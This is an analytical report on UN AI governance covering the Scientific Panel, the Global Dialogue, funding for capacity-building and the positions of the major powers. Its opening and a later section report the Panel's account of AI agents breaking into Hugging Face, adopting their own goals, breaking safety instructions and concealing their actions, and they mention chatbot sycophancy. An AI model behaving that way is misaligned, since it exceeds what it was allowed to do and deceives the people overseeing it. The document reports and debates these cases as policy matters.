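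The Panel drew an immediate lesson, that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, and a more serious one, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, break safety instructions and conceal what they are doing. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control. The likelihood of such a loss cannot be judged from a single incident that people stopped, but the incident is a counterexample to the claim that such behaviour occurs only in artificial tests.

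The Panel released the brief on 21 September as an "advance unedited version", while world leaders were meeting in New York. Oweke had noted in June that briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Accepting less scrutiny to publish quickly is reasonable for a recent incident, provided that the Panel corrects the text if new facts emerge.

### Criticisms and replies

#### Independence

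Tucker and colleagues criticize the Panel for not showing how it protects its independence, though they do not doubt its members' integrity. One of the colleagues, Virginia Dignum, served on the Advisory Body that recommended creating the Panel. The Panel named its donors but did not disclose how much each gave or on what conditions, and it did not publish its members' declarations of interests. Tucker and colleagues also want to know how members chose their topics and settled disagreements.

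The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interest in a searchable database. The IPCC keeps its experts' declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues propose that the Panel publish its declarations, set up a similar committee and make members step aside where they have a conflict. They also propose pooling the donations, so that no government pays for a particular piece of work, and separating the secretariat from ODET, which has its own policy aims.

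The UN replies that members must disclose their interests and that nobody in the organisation approves their findings. Members have also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. These safeguards protect fairly well against pressure from states but less well against industry influence, because a member who takes no instructions may still own shares in an AI company or depend on one for research money. The General Assembly requires members to disclose such interests but does not require the UN to publish the disclosures.

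In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Published declarations of interest would let readers judge how much such ties matter.

Tucker and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that the report emphasizes catastrophic risk and covers existing harms only thinly, in line with the interests of the Panel's most prominent members. The summary does give considerable space to the control of advanced AI, but the report also has whole chapters on human rights, children, languages and the economy. Tucker and colleagues are right, however, that the Panel did not explain how it ranked these subjects.

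#### Human responsibility

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the Panel's definition of AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act", which mentions neither objectives nor designers. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives". It dropped those words in 2023, and the EU then restored part of the idea by describing AI systems as "designed to operate" with some autonomy.

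Salvaggio thinks such language hides who makes the decisions. For example, the Panel wrote that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. He says companies strengthened this habit by training models on human ratings, then released the models because their business depends on keeping users engaged. A regulator who reads only the Panel's version might look for a flaw in the software and overlook the companies' incentives.

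The Panel did say elsewhere that "design and deployment decisions" are the main drivers of harm, a sentence Salvaggio himself praises. The Panel also needs a way to describe behaviour that no developer intended, because a company can be fully responsible for a system and still not understand why it did something. The definition could reflect both points by adding that people build AI systems and set their objectives.

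A similar dispute followed the September brief. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the Panel treated the Hugging Face breach mainly as a failure of the model and sidelined corporate liability. But the Panel did name poor cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, and the breach could be a failure of both the model and the company. Better security might have stopped the agents, and holding the company liable would give it a reason to improve, but neither would explain why the agents tried to break in.

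#### Concentration of power

The Panel warns that a few companies control AI, yet also wants more countries to adopt the technology. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) sees a contradiction between these positions. A country can build its own data centre and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models. If technology companies also supply the money or computing power for a global AI fund, developing countries may gain access to AI but become more dependent on those companies.

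The Panel recognised part of this problem, writing that countries relying on foreign models and infrastructure may lose practical control over standards and safeguards. It also noted that a country can run an open-weight model on its own computers, where the developer cannot withdraw it, although anyone can then remove the model's safeguards. McNeil's warning applies most to programmes that offer free access to one company's services, and less to training local engineers, who can use their skills with any supplier.

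#### Duplication

The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, considers the Panel redundant because UNESCO and ITU already cover the same ground, but no other standing UN body has a mandate to assess the science of AI regularly. The Panel overlaps more with the International AI Safety Report, which is led by the same scientist and already covers the risks of advanced AI every year. The two groups could reduce this overlap by sharing their reviews of the evidence, which would leave the Panel more time for subjects such as employment and languages.

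The foundation also complains that the Panel avoids the question of who owns AI. The members called the question of who will capture the economic gains a "core unresolved question" and left it open. Recommending that companies be broken up or taxed would have exceeded their mandate, but they could report the facts about who owns the largest AI companies and data centres, and who receives the profits.

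## What has the Global Dialogue on AI Governance achieved?

The Global Dialogue has given every government a regular place to discuss AI, and most of them attended its first meeting in July 2026. They did not agree on any text, and the General Assembly had not asked them to. The main written result is a summary by the two ambassadors who chaired the meeting. Governments have a harder task in 2027, when they must look for "common understandings" on AI governance in time for the high-level review of the Compact.

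### The mandate

In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly set up the Dialogue as a platform where governments and others can "discuss international cooperation" and share what they have learned. These discussions are meant to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and to close digital divides. So although safe AI is listed first among the Dialogue's seven subjects, a government that mainly wants help with capacity-building can say that the Dialogue is meant to provide it.

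The Assembly laid down a few rules:

- The Dialogue meets every year for up to two days, alternately in Geneva and New York, alongside an existing UN conference.
- The programme includes a plenary meeting with a segment for ministers, thematic discussions and a presentation of the Scientific Panel's annual report.
- The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developed and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write a summary.
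- The Dialogue, like the Panel, has no budget of its own. Donors may help, for example by paying for participants from developing countries to travel.

The co-chairs are responsible for the summary and can finish it without the approval of 193 governments, but a government can ignore any passage it dislikes.

### How governments changed paragraph 8

Governments nearly gave the Dialogue a more formal follow-up. In paragraph 8 of the resolution they set out what should come of the process beyond the summaries, and they rewrote it twice in the last two months of negotiation. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes the two drafts that came before the adopted text:

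| Version | Who leads | Process | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rev. 3, June 2025 | Co-facilitators whom the President of the Assembly appoints | Consultations | A resolution on AI governance |
| Rev. 4, 17 July 2025 | Co-facilitators of the high-level review | Negotiations between governments | A declaration on AI governance |
| Adopted text, 26 August 2025 | Co-chairs of the second Dialogue | Consultations between governments | "Common understandings on priority areas" |

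The Assembly could have used a resolution to give UN officials new tasks or open further negotiations. A declaration would have given governments agreed wording on how to govern AI. It would not have bound them, but it could have become the basis for a treaty, as the 1963 declaration on outer space did.

The Assembly did not define "common understandings", which could mean several pages of agreed text or a short list of topics. Governments also only have to agree on "priority areas", so they could name the safety of advanced AI as a priority without agreeing on any rules for it.

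The rewritten mandate still requires the co-chairs to try to get governments to agree on something, and no other part of it does. The Dialogue's discussions are multistakeholder, but the consultations on the one decision it is meant to prepare are between governments. Companies and civil society groups can send contributions to these consultations.

### The first session

The President of the General Assembly launched the Dialogue at a meeting in New York on 25 September 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. Five weeks later, she appointed Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, as the first co-chairs.

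They held six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, report that more than half of these came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent more than any other group. The co-chairs also asked how they should organise the Dialogue and which existing initiatives it should build on. They then combined the Assembly's seven subjects into four themes, as the United Nations sets out:

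| Theme in Geneva | Subjects from the resolution |
|---|---|
| Opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications |
| Bridging AI divides | Capacity gaps; open-source software, open data and open models |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safe AI systems; interoperability of governance |
| Human rights | Human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight |

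Brookings reports that governments were the only group in the consultations to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Submissions were voluntary, so the rankings are not a survey of world opinion. They still matter for 2027 because the common understandings will be agreed by governments alone.

#### Attendance

Delegations from 163 countries took part in the session on 6 and 7 July, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. All 193 member states could attend, but at least 30 did not, so Brookings was wrong to write that all of them took part. Still, far more countries participated than in any of the seven initiatives that the Advisory Body counted in 2024.

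Estimates of the number of people who took part vary more. In his closing speech, Tammsaar spoke of over 4,200 registered participants, according to an automatically generated transcript, the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The co-chairs' summary gives more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives 2,200. Part of the difference is probably due to people who registered but did not attend.

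#### What happened in Geneva

At the opening, Guterres asked for more than the General Assembly had requested. According to a co-chair of the safety discussion, quoted in a United Nations transcript, he wanted common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify that the systems meet them. He also proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge and called for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. He renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons, although the Assembly had limited the Dialogue to non-military matters.

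The Scientific Panel presented its preliminary report, and participants then discussed each of the four themes. UN agencies also launched an expanded online catalogue of their AI programmes, which governments had requested in the WSIS+20 resolution. A UNESCO official told the meeting that only 87 of the 623 capacity-building initiatives involved more than one UN body, a low share for an organisation that wants to coordinate others' work on AI.

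At a press briefing on the first day, an AFP journalist asked whether to expect a joint statement or anything else concrete. López pointed to the summary, an AI Partnership Hub where governments and organisations can list existing projects to find partners, and the common understandings that governments would decide on in 2027 (United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). The summary and the hub now exist. The hub is voluntary, and its value will depend on whether participants find partners through it.

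### What the summary settles

López and Tammsaar released their 18-page summary on 8 September 2026, two months after the session. They saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

| Area of convergence | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI holds promise but has wide-ranging effects, and countries need capacity as well as access. | Access to other countries' AI products is not enough. | How to weigh opportunities against risks |
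| Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. | Closing the gaps takes sustained investment. | Who pays, how much and by when |
| Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, "must be considered" throughout the life of an AI system. | Human rights belong on the agenda. | Which uses of AI human rights rule out |
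| No government, company or institution can govern AI alone. | The UN is a suitable place to meet. | Whether the UN should do more than host meetings |

The second area is the most useful because it could lead to specific promises. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) also argues that access to AI, together with the ability to govern it, is the theme most likely to produce commitments. But governments had already accepted most of this diagnosis in the Compact two years earlier. They disagree about money, and when a journalist in Geneva asked how large the planned AI fund would be, the President of the General Assembly could not give a figure.

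Governments agree less on human rights than they appear to. EJIL: Talk! compared delegations' statements in Geneva. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay explicitly based their approach on human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights. Leaving a subject out of a short speech does not necessarily mean opposing it, and all of them had accepted human rights as one of the Dialogue's subjects. Still, a duty to "consider" human rights is weak, since a government can consider them and still decide that something else matters more.

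Governments are closer to agreement on protecting children. Tammsaar thought they could put aside their ideological and political differences on child safety, and it would be an obvious candidate for a common understanding.

In the fourth area, the co-chairs call for more cooperation to "identify areas of possible convergence", which governments can support without agreeing on anything else. The description of the UN as a "distinctive convening platform" is also modest, in line with the Compact.

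None of the four areas of convergence covers testing advanced AI or keeping it under control. Safety shared one of the four themes with the interoperability of national rules, but only interoperability appears among the areas of convergence. Most non-governmental groups had ranked safety first, and both Guterres and the Scientific Panel had raised it in the opening session. If the co-chairs reported the discussion accurately, two days of talks did not bring governments noticeably closer on the risks that worry the Panel most.

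The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Governments still have to settle what AI governance should cover, what it should deal with first and who should be in charge of it.

### How observers judged the session

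The most favourable view is that the Geneva dialogue gave developing countries their first real chance to shape the international governance of AI. Several participants said so two weeks later at a closed discussion that Brookings helped to run, where speakers remained anonymous. The origin of the submissions supports this view, as does the co-chairs' summary, since two of its four areas address what most governments had ranked first. Developing countries therefore influenced how the co-chairs described the problem, but there is no evidence so far that they have influenced what richer countries and companies do about it.

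Other participants in the same discussion found the session abstract and saw no clear path forward. They doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models. One speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, like the conductor of an orchestra, instead of creating new frameworks.

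In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions of civil society groups called the session an "important start". They complained that the organisers had not given enough room to women and Indigenous Peoples, and that governments and other participants had few opportunities to talk directly. Their requests included help with visas and at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels.

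The coalitions also told the co-chairs what they wanted in the summary. They asked for:

- a precautionary approach as the baseline for developing and using AI
- checks on human rights before harm occurs, by both states and companies
- recognition that human rights law already applies to AI
- bans or moratoria on some uses, including biometric mass surveillance, harmful social scoring and systems that meaningfully increase the threat from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons

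None of these is among the four areas of convergence. The co-chairs could not have declared a ban on mass surveillance common ground without governments' support, so the omission reflects governments' positions more than the co-chairs' own. The coalitions' list also included AI that enables lethal force, which is largely outside the Dialogue's non-military mandate.

Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, praised the openness of the consultations but argued that the Dialogue "remains exactly that: a dialogue". Many of the harms discussed in Geneva were already well documented, they wrote, and the UN has no power to make companies or governments act on them. They thought the discussions seldom identified who was responsible for those harms. They also questioned an assumption underlying much of the summary, that more access to AI is always good for a poor country.

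The critics are right that enforcement is missing, but this criticism applies more to the Assembly's resolution than to how López and Tammsaar ran the meeting. One of the critics' proposals would need no new powers. They want the Dialogue to separate questions that still need discussion from harms that researchers have already established, and to base expectations of companies and governments on those harms. The next co-chairs could organise the agenda this way.

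Aneja and Gupta also regretted the absence of the United States. The country was not represented at a political level, but a White House adviser did speak in Geneva.

Some people had hoped the Dialogue would achieve much more. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) proposed a six-part roadmap for governments to negotiate over the first two sessions, including a common framework for testing frontier models and a mechanism to help national rules work together. The Geneva meeting produced none of the six parts. The paper itself had described the Dialogue as a "non-negotiating format", and governments had already removed the negotiated declaration from the resolution, so the roadmap required a negotiated outcome that governments had recently declined to promise.

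In his closing speech, Tammsaar said that the world has principles for governing AI but lacks practical mechanisms. He hoped that participants would come to New York with "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments". He was right that mechanisms are lacking, but the statements on human rights suggest that governments do not fully agree on the principles either. Governments can also fulfil paragraph 8 without making the kind of commitments he wanted.

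### What comes next

#### A new Secretary-General

Guterres's successor takes over on 1 January 2027, four months before the second session. Some participants in the Brookings discussion gave this change as one reason the way forward was unclear.

A new Secretary-General cannot rewrite the mandates of the Dialogue and the Panel, which come from the General Assembly. But the Assembly left the staffing of both bodies to the Secretary-General, so a successor with other priorities could give them less support. The Secretary-General also influences what governments discuss. In Geneva, Guterres asked for verified baselines for frontier AI, though no government had instructed him to. If his successor does not take up that request, governments will find it easier to leave the subject out of the common understandings.

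#### New York, May 2027

The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, back-to-back with a UN forum on science and technology for development. On 16 October 2026, the President of the General Assembly appointed the session's co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea.

Williams and Cha have a harder job than their predecessors and less time to do it. They have 199 days between their appointment and the opening of their conference, while López and Tammsaar had 248 before the opening in Geneva. Like the first pair, they have to organise a conference, but they also have to find something that governments can agree on. The Assembly's deadline for the common understandings is the high-level review, not May, so the consultations could continue into the summer.

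The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) identifies the main difficulty, which is that the Dialogue's openness gives it legitimacy but also makes it hard to agree on more than what every government already accepts. The Assembly did not say what should happen if governments fail to agree. If the co-chairs insist on unanimity, the result will probably cover capacity-building and the protection of children in general terms.

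The New York University centre suggests that Williams and Cha use the Scientific Panel's work to guide the consultations. That could bring safety, the Panel's main concern, back onto the list. A useful common understanding might be that governments need independent evidence about the most capable models before their release. They could accept that as a priority and leave the design of the tests for later.

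#### The high-level review

The common understandings will go to the high-level review of the Compact, where governments will consider how well they have carried it out. Both the Compact and resolution 79/325 place the review in the General Assembly's 82nd session, which begins in September 2027. The Center on International Cooperation expects the review that month, but governments could hold it as late as September 2028. Brookings mistakenly wrote that it would coincide with the Dialogue's New York session in May 2027, which falls in the Assembly's 81st session. The months between the New York session and the review give the co-chairs time to turn the discussions into something governments can use in the review.

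At the review, governments may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The Dialogue is less secure than the Panel, whose members will serve into 2029. Participants in the Brookings discussion understood that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, but the resolution is less clear. The Assembly decided that the Dialogue would meet "annually" and set no end date, but it named host conferences only for 2026 and 2027. Governments can therefore cite the resolution to argue either for continuing the Dialogue or for ending it.

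If governments hold the review in September 2027, they will have most of a year to confirm the Dialogue's future and find a host for 2028. If they wait until the summer of 2028, the UN may have to plan a third session without knowing whether governments want one.

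## What has been done to give poorer countries a share in AI?

UN agencies have trained people in poorer countries, and governments have started a network of national AI centres. But the fund that would pay for the computers, data and staff these countries lack is still a proposal. Guterres suggested 1 to 3 billion dollars for it in July 2025, and no government or company appears to have pledged anything since.

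Capacity-building takes up four of Objective 5's fourteen paragraphs, partly because the Group of 77 has 134 members, more than two-thirds of the General Assembly, and most of them use AI that other countries built. The principle was also uncontroversial, since China's resolution on the subject had passed without a vote that July. In paragraphs 60 to 62, governments support training, open models, better data sets and affordable computing. In paragraph 63, on funding, they call for more investment, "particularly from the private sector and philanthropy", and ask the Secretary-General for "voluntary" funding options, which ruled out a compulsory levy on AI companies or fixed contributions from states.

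### Access and capacity

A country has access to AI if its people can use a system, such as a chatbot on their phones. It has the capacity to shape AI if they can also test, adapt and replace the system. The main argument for capacity-building is that a government cannot govern AI systems it is unable to test or adapt.

AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to a brief that the Scientific Panel released on 22 November 2026 (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). Suppose a health ministry wants clinics to use a chatbot that answers patients in a Caribbean creole, but the developer has tested it mostly in English. To find out whether the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the ministry needs creole speakers with medical training, test questions and someone who can interpret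 the results. To correct it, the ministry also needs local data and computing power. Without these, it can only trust the developer or refuse the product. The Next Web (2026) reports the Panel's warning that poorer nations may be unable to "build, inspect, or audit" the systems they depend on.

The argument is too strong as a general rule. Many governments rely on foreign regulators' tests of medicines, and a parliament can ban facial recognition or make companies liable for harm without running any models. But a foreign test of a chatbot is less useful than a foreign test of a drug, because the chatbot's answers change with language and setting.

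Guterres drew a similar distinction in his reply to paragraph 63, the UN Secretary-General's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). He divided countries into five tiers and described which kinds of money suit them:

| Tier | Typical situation | Most suitable money |
|---|---|---|
| 0. AI nascent | No national AI strategy or no plan to carry it out; unreliable power and internet; little usable data | Taxes, aid, philanthropy |
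| 1. AI experimenters | Basic computing in universities or government; first pilots in health, education or farming | Taxes, aid, philanthropy |
| 2. AI ready | National data centres or computing clusters; some start-ups | Development banks, combined with philanthropy and partnerships with companies |
| 3. AI-enabled | AI in wide use; stable energy; skilled workforce | The same mix, with more private investment |
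| 4. AI developers | Companies and institutes that train large models | Private shares and loans |

Private investors seldom lend to countries in the lowest two tiers, because the likely return is too low for the risk. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

### The Global Fund on AI

Guterres proposed the Global Fund on AI mainly for tier 0 countries. It would give each of them a "minimum irreducible" capacity, meaning enough skills, computing power, data and models to try out AI safely, as well as a national strategy and a part in international cooperation. He thought $1–3 billion could move a group of countries up to tier 1 in two to four years. That is 10 to 30 times the $100 million that negotiators had deleted from the Compact a year earlier.

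The Fund's design draws on health funds. Donors, UN bodies and representatives of the receiving countries would sit on a steering committee, while independent technical panels would assess proposals. The Fund would publish contributions and decisions, and close once it had met its goals. Guterres also proposed a platform where donors could coordinate their spending and a service to match gifts, such as training or computing time, with countries that want them.

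He also suggested some less usual sources of money:

- **Technology platforms** could donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions.
- **Cryptocurrency exchanges** could make similar small contributions.
- **Donor governments** could make binding pledges over many years and sell bonds against them, so that the Fund could spend the money early.
- **Creditor governments** could cancel debt if the debtor invested the same amount in AI capacity.

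The first idea would raise 3 billion dollars only if the platforms handled 30 trillion dollars of transactions at the lower rate, or 6 trillion at the higher one. Guterres compared it with the airline ticket charge that supports Unitaid, a global health agency. That charge has raised over 2.5 billion dollars since 2006, or roughly 130 million a year. At that pace, the Fund would need about 23 years to reach 3 billion. France and several other countries also made the airline charge compulsory, while technology platforms would be free to stop paying.

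#### How the General Assembly responded

The Assembly has neither created nor rejected the Fund. In resolution 79/325, adopted eight weeks after the date of Guterres's report, governments listed "capacity gaps" among the Global Dialogue's subjects but did not mention the Fund. They encouraged UN bodies to offer poorer countries tailored help within their existing "mandates and resources".

Governments left the Fund out of the AI section of the WSIS+20 resolution too. Global Partners Digital reports that the Group of 77 wanted stronger commitments on AI capacity-building and technology transfer, while the EU and others wanted to keep the Compact's approach and largely prevailed. Besides the AI fellowship, the Group of 77 got a task force under ITU to study the financing of digital development in general. The task force has no new money and will report in 2027.

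*Objective 5.9*, on the United Nations' tracker, marks paragraph 63 "completed" because the Secretary-General submitted his report. This is accurate, since governments had asked only for options, but a reader could easily take it to mean that financing exists.

In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the Fund, the top of his range. According to UN News (2026), he said this was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue, which is true only of the very few companies with revenue above $300 billion. In July he promised to present recommendations for the Fund soon, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. The Fund was still something he had "proposed" at the Barbados summit on AI safety that November, five weeks before his term ended.

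#### The Fund beside one data centre

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, said in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs 50 to 60 billion dollars. The plan for OpenAI's Stargate project was to spend 500 billion dollars on ten gigawatts of capacity, or 50 billion dollars per gigawatt.

| | Fund of 1 billion dollars | Fund of 3 billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
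| Share of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre | About 2% | 5 to 6% |
| Capacity it would buy at that price | 17 to 20 megawatts | 50 to 60 megawatts |
| Equal share for each of the UN's 92 most vulnerable members | 11 million dollars | 33 million dollars |
| The same share per year, over four years | 2.7 million dollars | 8 million dollars |

The 92 are the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states. Guterres expected most countries in tiers 0 and 1 to be among them. The Fund would start with only some of the 92, so that each could receive more.

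Eight million dollars a year could pay for a small national AI centre with a few dozen specialists and a modest set of computers. It is hard to judge whether that would be enough for Guterres's minimum, because he gave no cost per country. The Fund could not enable any of these countries to compete with OpenAI or DeepSeek, and he did not suggest that it should.

### Other schemes

#### Networks and training

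Guterres also invited governments to offer national centres for exchange and training. This went better, perhaps because a government can nominate an institute it already pays for. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*, on a session at the New Delhi summit, lists the first 14 countries to do so. Six are in Africa (Ethiopia, Guinea, Kenya, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and five in Asia (China, India, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam). The others are Brazil, Trinidad and Tobago, and Slovakia, the only EU member. The United States was not among the 14, so the network, which Saudi Arabia and Kenya had helped start, began largely as cooperation among developing countries. By July the number of countries had grown to more than 20.

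#### Money outside the UN

Guterres listed much larger promises made elsewhere. A 2025 summit in Rwanda resolved to create a 60-billion-dollar AI fund for Africa, and the European Union launched a plan to invest 200 billion euros, mostly in its own economy. He warned that several such promises had no identified source of funding. Even if the African fund covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable countries in other regions might get nothing from the recent schemes.

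Companies have provided some money, at least on a small scale, but have preferred to spend it on programmes they control. In September 2024 the US government announced a partnership with eight companies, including Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI. They committed more than 100 million dollars, of which 10 million was credit for Amazon's cloud service, according to Tech.co's *Tech Giants Join US Government to Close AI Access Gap*. At the Summit of the Future, Google announced 120 million dollars for AI education, as The Decoder's *Google commits $120 million to global AI education* reports.

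#### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the cheapest way for poorer countries to build AI capacity. A university can download one without paying a licence fee and adapt it to a local language with a small fraction of the data and computing needed to train a model from scratch. It still needs computers and skilled staff, and it has to check that its changes have not weakened the model's safeguards, a task that would otherwise fall to the developer.

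#### Regional pools of processors

Participants at the Barbados summit proposed that governments, companies and philanthropies set up regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The aim was to give every country a basic level of computing power.

Pooling makes sense because a small country's demand is uneven. If ten countries each needed 100 GPUs for five weeks a year and each bought its own, they would own 1,000 GPUs and use them less than a tenth of the time. If they took turns, 100 GPUs could serve all ten in 50 weeks. In practice, several countries would want the GPUs at once, so the saving would be smaller. They would also have to agree on who hosts the GPUs, who pays for electricity and who goes first, and the host could cut off the others in a dispute.

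### Will the Fund stay empty?

The evidence so far supports the sceptics. WSIS's voluntary Digital Solidarity Fund failed, and governments have had Guterres's options for well over a year.

Guterres's best counterexample is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which also depends on voluntary contributions. It has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. That is nearly $3 billion a year, about as much as he wants for AI in total. Voluntary funds can therefore raise enough money if donors care enough. But the health fund pays out against targets that donors can count, such as the number of patients on treatment, and it is much harder to say what an AI fund should count. Guterres, for example, cited a German training course for officials, "over 87 per cent" of whose graduates had implemented national AI strategies within 18 months. A single official cannot implement a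 national strategy, so it is unclear what the figure measures.

At the Global Dialogue in July, the South Centre (2026) addressed both problems by calling on governments to carry out their commitments with financing and "measurable progress". The two demands support each other because donors are more likely to pay for results they can see. The number of AI systems a government tested before buying them, and the number it then rejected or had corrected, might be a better measure of progress than the number of strategies.

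Bonds would partly solve the problem, because donors cannot quietly drop a legally binding pledge. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, nearly doubled its funding in five years this way. Guterres thought AI bonds would be especially suitable for data centres, but that seems doubtful, because donors would repay the bonds over 10 to 20 years and the chips would be out of date long before then.

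### Does the aid buy dependence?

Guterres's own proposal supports McNeil's objection that a fund supplied by technology companies would tie poorer countries to them. Under the proposal, companies could offer services at cost, or for less than the market price, "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools". A company that offers cheap cloud credits on those terms is looking for customers. Once a ministry has built its systems on one provider's cloud, leaving may be expensive, and the provider can raise the price.

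Under the safeguards Guterres included, companies would provide only what a country had requested, and the Fund's advisory group would hear from civil society and smaller donors "without undue preponderance of commercial interests". These rules would help more if donors gave cash, because a country could then choose its supplier.

Some kinds of dependence are also worse than others. Credits run out, and a provider can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. A GPU bought by a regional pool keeps working, and so does an open-weight model downloaded by a university. The pool still has to go to a foreign company for the next generation of chips, but most rich countries share that dependence, and no realistic amount of aid would remove it.

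Some civil society groups want a different goal. In their *Joint statement* of July 2026, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance called for an AI "paradigm" that is led by developing countries and respects human rights and environmental limits. On this view, a country should also be able to decide that it doesn't need a particular kind of AI.

### Does capacity-building displace safety?

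Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the consultations for the Global Dialogue, and safety was not among the areas of convergence in Geneva. A critic could conclude that the UN is spending its limited time on spreading AI while the dangers of advanced AI grow. According to allAfrica, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Barbados summit that AI was to some extent advancing faster than the work on safety, but he also wanted AI to spread faster, especially in developing countries.

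The summit's co-host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados, rejected the choice between safety and inclusion. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, she argued that the two are inseparable because a state that cannot understand and regulate AI cannot protect its people. Her argument is a good one for dangers that depend on local conditions. The creole-speaking testers in the health ministry's case, for example, are doing safety work that the developer is unlikely to do for them.

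Her answer works less well for the dangers that most worry the Scientific Panel. A testing centre in Bridgetown could not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, and it would normally get access to a new model only after release. Capacity-building would help Barbados judge such an incident and argue about it with other governments, but preventing such incidents depends on the companies that build advanced AI and the few governments that can regulate them directly.

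## Where do the major powers and the developing countries stand?

Most governments support the UN's work on AI, and the United States is the main opponent. The European Union wants the Scientific Panel to be independent, China wants it to focus on capacity-building, and the Group of 77 wants technology, money and a say in the rules. The United States joined the consensus on the Compact but later opposed the bodies that resulted from it. It prefers to deal with China directly, and in 2026 the two countries agreed to talk about AI and to alert each other to serious incidents.

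### The United States

#### From consensus to opposition

The American position hardened in less than two years. The Biden administration accepted the Compact in September 2024, after arguing against new panels and funds. On 26 August 2025, seven months into President Trump's second term, the United States also let the General Assembly adopt resolution 79/325 without a vote, although it could have asked for one. At the same meeting, according to the United Nations, the American delegate requested a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. She cast the only vote against it, complaining that it duplicated the UN's own efforts.

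A month later, the White House was openly hostile to UN governance of AI, though willing to use AI in international cooperation. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would develop an AI system to help enforce the ban on biological weapons, and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive part.

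On 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointment of the Panel's 40 members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result:

| Vote | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 117 | Including China and the United Kingdom |
| Against | 2 | United States, Paraguay |
| Abstaining | 2 | Tunisia, Ukraine |
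| Not voting | 72 | |

American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. Ukraine's delegate supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee, who he said had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

The American delegate called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to return to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

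This argument is legally weak. The Charter gives the Assembly broad powers of discussion, neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can regulate anything, and the Dialogue covers human rights, which the delegate counted among the UN's core missions. The argument is stronger politically, because a country whose companies lead the industry has more to lose from international rules than most, and even non-binding reports may help bring about binding rules.

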